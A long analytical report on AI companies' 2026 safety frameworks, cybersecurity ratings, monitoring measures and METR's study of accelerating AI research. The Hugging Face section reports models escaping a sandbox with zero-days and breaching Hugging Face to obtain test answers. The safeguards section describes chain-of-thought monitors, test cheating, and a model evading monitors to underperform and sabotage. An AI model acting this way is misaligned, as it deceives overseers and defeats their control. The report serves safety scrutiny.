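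The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The researchers therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies could close much of this gap without new research, for example by appointing an auditor.

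All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Koessler and colleagues had criticised the same gap in 2024.

SaferAI graded the companies' written policies, and a company may do better or worse in practice. Anthropic's 34% is also no longer a reliable guide, because SaferAI graded its policy before version 3. The new version would probably lose points for lacking a promise to pause and gain some for its overall risk assessments.

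The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. In July 2025 a panel of independent experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F. No company got better than a D for its planning against existential risks. Anthropic came first in both gradings, and both gave the industry low marks, though they used different methods. Neither measures how dangerous a company's models are, so a company with a good grade can still release the most dangerous model.

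### A common threshold based on expected harm

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum that every developer would have to meet, with a shared way of measuring it. Any company could set a stricter limit for itself. For deliberate misuse, the common unit would be the harm that a model adds in an average year. The calculation starts with separate routes to harm, which they call pathways. For each one,

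expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The next step is to do this twice for each pathway, once with the AI model and once without it, and to add up the differences:

added harm = sum over all pathways of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

Because the result depends on who can use the model, Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a number that reflects how the model is released. The number is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers and less than 1 if only vetted users have access. It can be more than 1 if anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and build the model into other software.

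Here is the calculation for an invented model and two kinds of crime:

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud without AI | 10,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Email fraud with AI | 20,000 | 2% | $1,000 | $400,000 |
| Ransomware without AI | 100 | 5% | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ransomware with AI | 110 | 10% | $200,000 | $2,200,000 |

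The model adds $300,000 of harm through fraud and $1.2 million through ransomware, or $1.5 million in total. If the limit is $1 million a year, releasing the model to the public would exceed it. If vetting users reduces exposure to a tenth, the added harm is $150,000, which is within the limit. If publishing the weights doubles exposure, the added harm is $3 million. Whether the model is acceptable therefore depends on how it is released, which a rating of ability alone doesn't account for.

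The chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each stage an intruder has to get through. If each of four stages has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. Raising the chance at each stage to 70% lifts the total to 24%, almost four times as high. This is one reason scores on single hacking challenges can understate the danger.

Anterola and colleagues started from their estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They assumed a model with the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and used the state laws' $1 billion figure for a single incident as a yearly limit on added harm. To stay within that limit, a company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. That implies that public release without this reduction would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

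They rightly call these figures illustrative. The $500 billion baseline comes from published research, but they chose the number of extra attacks, the effect on success rates and the release multipliers themselves. Their conclusion about public access is better supported, because the added harm stays above $1 billion even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime's cost. Whether vetting users would be enough depends on how often criminals get through, and the companies would have to provide data on that.

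Their proposed minimum for cybersecurity therefore doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It would take effect when a model first completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, with a fixed computing allowance and a number of trials set in advance. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This wouldn't prevent that, because with the method they name, a single success in any number of trials puts the lower end above zero (about 0.25% for one success in 10). Requiring more than 1% would solve the problem, since two successes in 10 give about 2.5%.

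For automated research, Anterola and colleagues don't count harms at all and ask instead whether AI progress has broken away from its earlier trend.

They used the expected-harm method for biology as well, but concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. For cybercrime, they could use records of past incidents, estimates of total losses and realistic simulations. Biological attacks are so rare that there is no comparable record of how many people try, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left the size of AI's effect on novices very uncertain.

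In an invented example, there are between one and 100 attempts a year, each with a chance of success between one in 1,000 and one in 10, and each success kills between 100 and a million people. Expected deaths then range from 0.1 a year to 10 million a year. Any limit a regulator might choose would fall within that range, so the calculation could not show whether a model exceeded it.

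## Cybersecurity ratings rise from High to Critical (February to November 2026)

Hacking ability is easier to test than help with biological weapons, because a tester can have a model attack a real browser, or a copy of a company's network, and see whether it gets in. Cybersecurity ratings also rose faster than biological ones. In November 2025 OpenAI still judged its new coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be below High for cybersecurity. Ten months later it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level on its scale, and released the model two days after that.

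| Date (2026) | Model | Cybersecurity rating | Who could use its most advanced hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | Logged-in users, with monitoring |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | None | Selected organisations |
| 7 August | Astra | Critical not ruled out | Not yet released |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber | High | Vetted security testers |
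| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | A small group of testers at first |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Some vetted security testers |

### What High and Critical mean

In cybersecurity, a High model removes what limits the number of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of important flaws. At this level, OpenAI fears many more attacks of the kinds that already happen.

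A model is rated Critical if it can produce zero-day exploits, including the most serious kind, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned that a single person could use such a model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

The 2023 version of Critical required exploits across all software projects, which perhaps no model would ever manage, so the 2025 wording made the level somewhat easier to reach. Even so, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, said the level seemed extremely high and called the wording of High vague. Critical is also vague, because OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or whether a model that finds only moderately serious flaws could qualify.

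Besides the usual protections for a High model, a High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses the model on a large scale inside the company. A Critical rating halts further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards.

### GPT-5.3-Codex is treated as High

OpenAI had expected its models to reach High soon. On one set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach High.

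OpenAI chose its tests by looking at past cyber incidents that had done severe harm. Each had required three skills: finding serious flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a separate test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using flaws | Professional hacking challenges | No material difference | No material difference |
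| Consistency | 34 real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Whole operations | 15 attacks on simulated networks | 8 solved | 12 solved |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. Its predecessor had fallen short on consistency, but the two models' scores there differed by only three percentage points. OpenAI ran each of the 34 web challenges three times, so that gap is about three successful runs out of 102. The improvement on the simulated networks was much larger, but OpenAI counted a network as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would meet that standard more than half the time.

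The networks also had no live defenders, and the model failed the scenario closest to having them, which required it to avoid setting off alarms. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it applied the rating as a precaution, as it had in biology the year before.

Outside tests gave mixed results. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, scored 100% on the same challenges, but Irregular ran the older models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the firm's more realistic multi-stage scenarios. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in real software, and the model was still producing new results after tens of hours. On this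 evidence, the model was near the threshold, and OpenAI was right not to claim more.

A month later, OpenAI applied the same protections to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### The complaint about missing safeguards

Within a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. OpenAI's framework requires a model rated High in cybersecurity to have safeguards that detect misalignment, such as deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging their research. The group argued that OpenAI hadn't put these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune). If so, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

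OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the system card, it called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", appears in the framework's column explaining the danger, but the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's interpretation fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to escape its developer's control. But it is a weak reading of the text, which OpenAI could have amended before the release.

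OpenAI also had little evidence about autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It added safeguards against misuse because it couldn't be sure the model was below High. But it left out the safeguards that long-range autonomy would have required, although it couldn't rule out that capability either. OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring can't prevent harm well enough to meet the formal requirement.

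### Mythos Preview and the 32-step network

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. They used it for defensive work under Project Glasswing, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so the company was not required by a rating to restrict the model.

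The clearest outside result for Mythos Preview comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Such a long attack requires great reliability because the chances of getting through each step multiply. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 90% chance of success at each one would finish only about 3% of the time. To finish 30% of the time, it would need about a 96% chance at each step. The ability to recover from a failed step, which reasoning training improves, is therefore very important.

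The result suggests a High rating on OpenAI's scale. A model that takes over a company network by itself comes close to automating a whole operation, and a criminal who can attack hundreds of companies doesn't need to succeed every time. The result is weaker evidence for Critical, which requires a model to attack hardened targets using either new flaws or new strategies.

### The Hugging Face break-in

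In July, two OpenAI models escaped a locked-down test environment by using a zero-day exploit to reach the open internet. They then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reportedly to get the answers to the hacking test they were taking. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI had rated Sol High rather than Critical, explaining that the model had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. The safeguards that came with this rating applied to the released product, but the break-in happened in an internal test. OpenAI later concluded that the product's safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in.

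Testing a model without its safeguards is fairly safe in biology, because a model that answers a virology question can't release a virus. It is riskier in cybersecurity, because the model actually hacks during the test and may escape through a flaw in the test environment. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

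Several AI safety experts argued that the models had already reached Critical. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. The models had spent a weekend trying different ways into Hugging Face and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

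Johnston also gave the best counterargument. One successful attack doesn't show that a model can find zero-days "of all severity levels" or in "many" systems. The threshold might require more serious flaws, such as ones that give control of a computer's operating system. The second definition of Critical fits the incident better, because the models devised a complete attack that nobody had asked for. Whether it applies depends on how novel the attack was and how well defended Hugging Face was.

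The incident didn't prove that either model was Critical. But OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February because it couldn't rule High out, and by that standard it should have treated at least the unreleased model as possibly Critical in July. In this sense the critics were right that the label came late. Straight after the incident, before it changed any rating, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.

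The break-in also reopened the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were now.

### The evidence that Astra is Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* made clear that the finding was preliminary and not yet a rating.

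OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for flaws that are already public. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

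Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Against the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it found several flaws and combined them to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

One browser and one operating system arguably aren't "many" systems. OpenAI also described the assessments as expert-led without explaining how much the experts helped, although the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention. Astra also had clear limits, scoring 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test in which a model is given a known flaw and must attack a remote target, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

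The last objection is the weakest, because an attacker needs only one way in. The other two are fair criticisms of what OpenAI had published by 1 September, but evidence from its next model largely resolves them.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and rated it Critical as well. It is a version of Astra further trained to find flaws, test how attackers could use them, and fix them.

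| Target | What GPT-6 Cyber did |
|---|---|
| Firefox | Found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity |
| Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | Helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, of which 588 were previously unknown |
| Engineering software in a mock power plant | Found two previously unknown flaws |
| ExploitGym | Scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber |

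The Firefox and Linux figures come from OpenAI, as reported by CNA, a Singapore news outlet. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 Linux exploits with the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), so the new model produced more than five times as many.

Firefox is a particularly good test because earlier AI models had already searched it. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead described it as one of the most hardened and scrutinised programs in the world at the start of 2026 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). Mozilla also judged the severity of the flaws itself, so that part of the evidence doesn't depend on OpenAI's claims.

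The power-plant test, run by the industrial security firm Dragos, is closer to the other definition of Critical. Dragos told the model almost nothing about the simulated plant, but the model worked out which machines controlled physical equipment, then found flaws that exposed the settings protecting the plant's circuits.

Many attackers could afford to copy the Linux work if they had such a model. TechCrunch estimated that the work cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is less than $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws.

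A browser, an operating system and industrial software can reasonably count as "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the Critical rating doesn't look overstated for GPT-6 Cyber. It probably wasn't overstated for Astra either, because a rating is supposed to cover abilities that a determined attacker could bring out of a stolen model, and GPT-6 Cyber shows what Astra can do after additional training.

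Some published scores are poor measures of ability because they also depend on whether a model is willing to do the task. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, and Astra completed none because it refused them all. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of a set of advanced requests, far more than the standard version of Sol, yet OpenAI rated both High. The equal ratings are consistent with the different scores because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Cyber partly to refuse less. According to The Next Web, it did worse than Sol at finding flaws and writing reports about them.

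### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the announcement of 7 August, OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It had already begun to monitor training and testing runs in which its strongest models used tools, and it now extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and chain of thought. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by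 the models it covers.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

These delays were costly, but they fell short of the halt that the framework prescribes. Smaller training runs continued throughout August. OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't apply because it had not yet rated Astra Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had restarted the large run and declared the safeguards sufficient for release, so the strictest rule in the framework never took full effect. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to specify the safeguards a Critical model would need. It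 ended up working them out for a model it already had, and judged for itself that they were good enough.

### Whether the safeguards work

OpenAI tries to stop criminals from using a Critical model and to stop the model from doing damage on its own. Against criminals, it relies on refusals, classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, a large improvement on Sol's 59%. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, though, and a patient attacker can try many times.

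OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check what the model does on its own. The model could try to solve the tasks properly or cheat by attacking the systems around the test, as the models had done in July. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a similar set of tests, GPT-6 Cyber avoided an off-limits service 99.93% of the time, and every time when OpenAI gave it safety instructions.

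Anthropic reported a comparable change. It tested its models in a deliberately weakened environment with more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and Mythos 5.2 was more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to suspect that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a related problem: Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from such adversarial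 tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, reading the chain of thought is one of the main safeguards for a Critical model, and it works less well on Astra than on the model before it.

The incidents continued despite the new controls. The Insider reported that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models again in late September, after more agents got out of control. OpenAI resumed training in October with the models cut off from the internet.

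### Vetted access and its costs

Security professionals do many of the same things as criminals. They look for flaws, write exploits to prove the flaws are real, and break into networks whose owners have hired them to try. A model that refuses all such requests is useless to them, so both companies now check who the user is.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August, Daybreak Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity blocks, and Daybreak Red added the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber for testing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue to most defenders for jobs such as reviewing code and checking that a fix works. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected Red customers.

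Everyone else encounters more mistakes. When OpenAI tested the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the responses it flagged belonged in the restricted categories. It also missed about 11% of the responses that should have been flagged. OpenAI chose this balance because it preferred false alarms to missed attacks. The examples were much harder than ordinary traffic, so most users would have seen fewer errors.

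By the summer, many defenders were complaining of high refusal rates from all the leading companies' models. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They might interrupt legitimate work that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity, especially during long agent runs.

Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails. This is a good argument for making vetting quick and generous. But unless open-weight models are about as good as Astra or GPT-6 Cyber, it is a poor reason to give everyone the full abilities of those models, because attackers would get them too.

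Anthropic has reported the clearest reduction in these problems. Help Net Security reported that, in early testing, Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the eliminated blocks were probably mistakes. But a weaker filter would also block fewer requests, so the drop is an improvement only if outsiders find the new version equally hard to get around.

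Vetting also affects who gets the best defensive tools. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, so a defender limited to Opus would have missed roughly 150 more. Anthropic lets large business customers who haven't passed its cybersecurity vetting run Mythos on their own code through a separate product. This seems a sensible way to reach more defenders without giving them a general hacking tool.

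### What the label adds

By November, OpenAI and Anthropic each sold a powerful general model that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests, and kept a less restricted version for vetted users. Only OpenAI reached this arrangement through a formal threshold. Yet Anthropic had been stricter in the spring, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, whereas OpenAI released Astra at its highest danger level and withheld only some functions.

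A model rated Critical may therefore still be available to the public. OpenAI no longer lowers a rating when it adds safeguards, so the rating reflects what the model could do without them and gives readers very little information about the risk from using it.

The rating has more effect inside the company. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool use by Astra and paused work because it could no longer rule out the Critical level.

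Outsiders can also cite a written threshold against the company that set it. Calvin and Johnston could compare OpenAI's conduct with its threshold in February and again in July, and California's attorney general could do the same. Nobody could bring that complaint against Anthropic, because it never promised to do anything when a model reached a given level of hacking ability. Under current law, OpenAI's more specific commitment therefore carries more legal risk than Anthropic's lack of a threshold.

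OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Most of the document dates from 2023, as Axios noted, and models are now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. If the new version specifies in advance what safeguards a Critical model needs and what must stop while OpenAI decides on the rating, the company would have less freedom to decide both in the same month it wants to release a model.

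## Automated AI research and the limits of rating one model at a time (August to December 2026)

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published its judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the company's threshold for automated AI research. The next day it told prospective shareholders that the company had met that threshold. These statements don't contradict each other, because Anthropic can meet the threshold if its models improve fast enough, even if no single model qualifies. Biology and cybersecurity ratings don't work this way, because a company tests one model and protects that model according to the result.

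### What the thresholds measure

An AI system that is good at AI research could help build a system that is even better at it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research estimated that perhaps a few dozen top researchers are behind the biggest advances. A company with a model as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. Such rapid progress would leave less time to deal with every other danger from AI.

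OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy both set thresholds for what a model can do and for the speed of progress.

| | What the model can do | How fast progress goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps as much as a very capable mid-career engineer working for each researcher, compared with 2024 | No threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical | Does research at a superhuman level | Produces a new generation, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
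| Anthropic | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Two years of progress in one, due substantially to AI |

OpenAI calls its fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, since nobody can confirm it until it has lasted for months. In February 2026, the company placed GPT-5.3-Codex below High for self-improvement but treated it as High for cybersecurity.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions Anthropic attaches to the doubling. The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold can apply before the doubling happens, because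 Anthropic need only "observe or expect" it.

### Two years of progress in one

Suppose a company scores its models on an index, and without AI's help its best score rises by 15 points a year. If its best model scores 100 today, the company would expect 115 after one year and 130 after two. If it reaches 130 after the first year, it has made two years of progress in one.

That condition concerns results. It is easy to confuse with a doubling of researchers' productivity, a much weaker condition that Anthropic's policy explicitly distinguishes from it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, explains the difference in three steps.

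Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. AI that speeds up research doesn't directly speed up the growth in computing. If each source provided half of the old rate of progress, doubling the total while computing grows as before would require better methods to provide three halves of the old rate instead of one half, so researchers would have to find them three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

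Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, so faster work doesn't bring proportionally faster discoveries. In a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Finding methods three times as fast would take nine times the labour. With both assumptions,

overall pace = ½ + ½ × √(researchers' productivity)

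| Productivity, compared with no AI | Pace of finding better methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Doubling everyone's productivity would therefore speed up overall progress by only about a fifth.

Cotra then accounts for diminishing returns. Once researchers find the easy improvements sooner, they have to work harder for the next ones, and the human workforce isn't growing any faster to make up for it. The help from AI therefore has to keep increasing to hold progress at double the old pace. She guesses that it would need to be about tenfold after several months, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

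Anthropic's staff report productivity gains close to Cotra's tenfold guess. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the company's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The match gives Cotra's argument some support, but not much, because her model could have produced any figure from 4 to well over 10 and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

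Counting code is no better as a measure of productivity. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a survey of 130 employees that March, the median estimate of the gain from Mythos Preview was fourfold, and Anthropic thought even that was a little high. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considered a case in which coding takes half of a researcher's time, the other half can't go any faster, and every idea needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding would then only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would mean that staff were writing at least four times as much code for each idea, and nobody knows how much the extra code is worth.

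### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic's public position changed considerably in three months.

| Date (2026) | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report, on models as of 15 July | Acceleration of less than 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first filing for its share sale | The company might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold, but has designated no current model as exceeding it |
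| 5 November | METR's two reports | Progress is about twice as fast, and Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | The model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | The company has met the threshold |

In a review published in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

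In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

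METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

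METR was right about the wording. "Less than a factor of 2" was true of the estimate but gave the wrong impression, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. But METR did not accuse Anthropic of reaching the wrong decision. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

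The trust that oversees Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not. Mowshowitz thought it should ask for one at least the next time.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing, staff surveys and some of Anthropic's forecasts. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

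METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On the invented index above, that would be a gain of 28.5 points in a year instead of 15, with an interval of 22.5 to 42.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its method of analysis. When it included other developers' models, it got 1.4. To explain this gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies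 do. Overall, METR judged that the pace had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that the public had not seen. These internal models make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, at Mythos Preview, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could argue this. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier system card.

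METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but METR attributed most of the present speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so by METR's guess AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Staff told METR that the gain came mostly from people using AI as an assistant, not from AI doing research by itself.

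METR saw no serious bottleneck in methods, data or computing that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

METR also said it might be overestimating the acceleration, because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could instead be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index had sometimes understated how useful new models were in practice.

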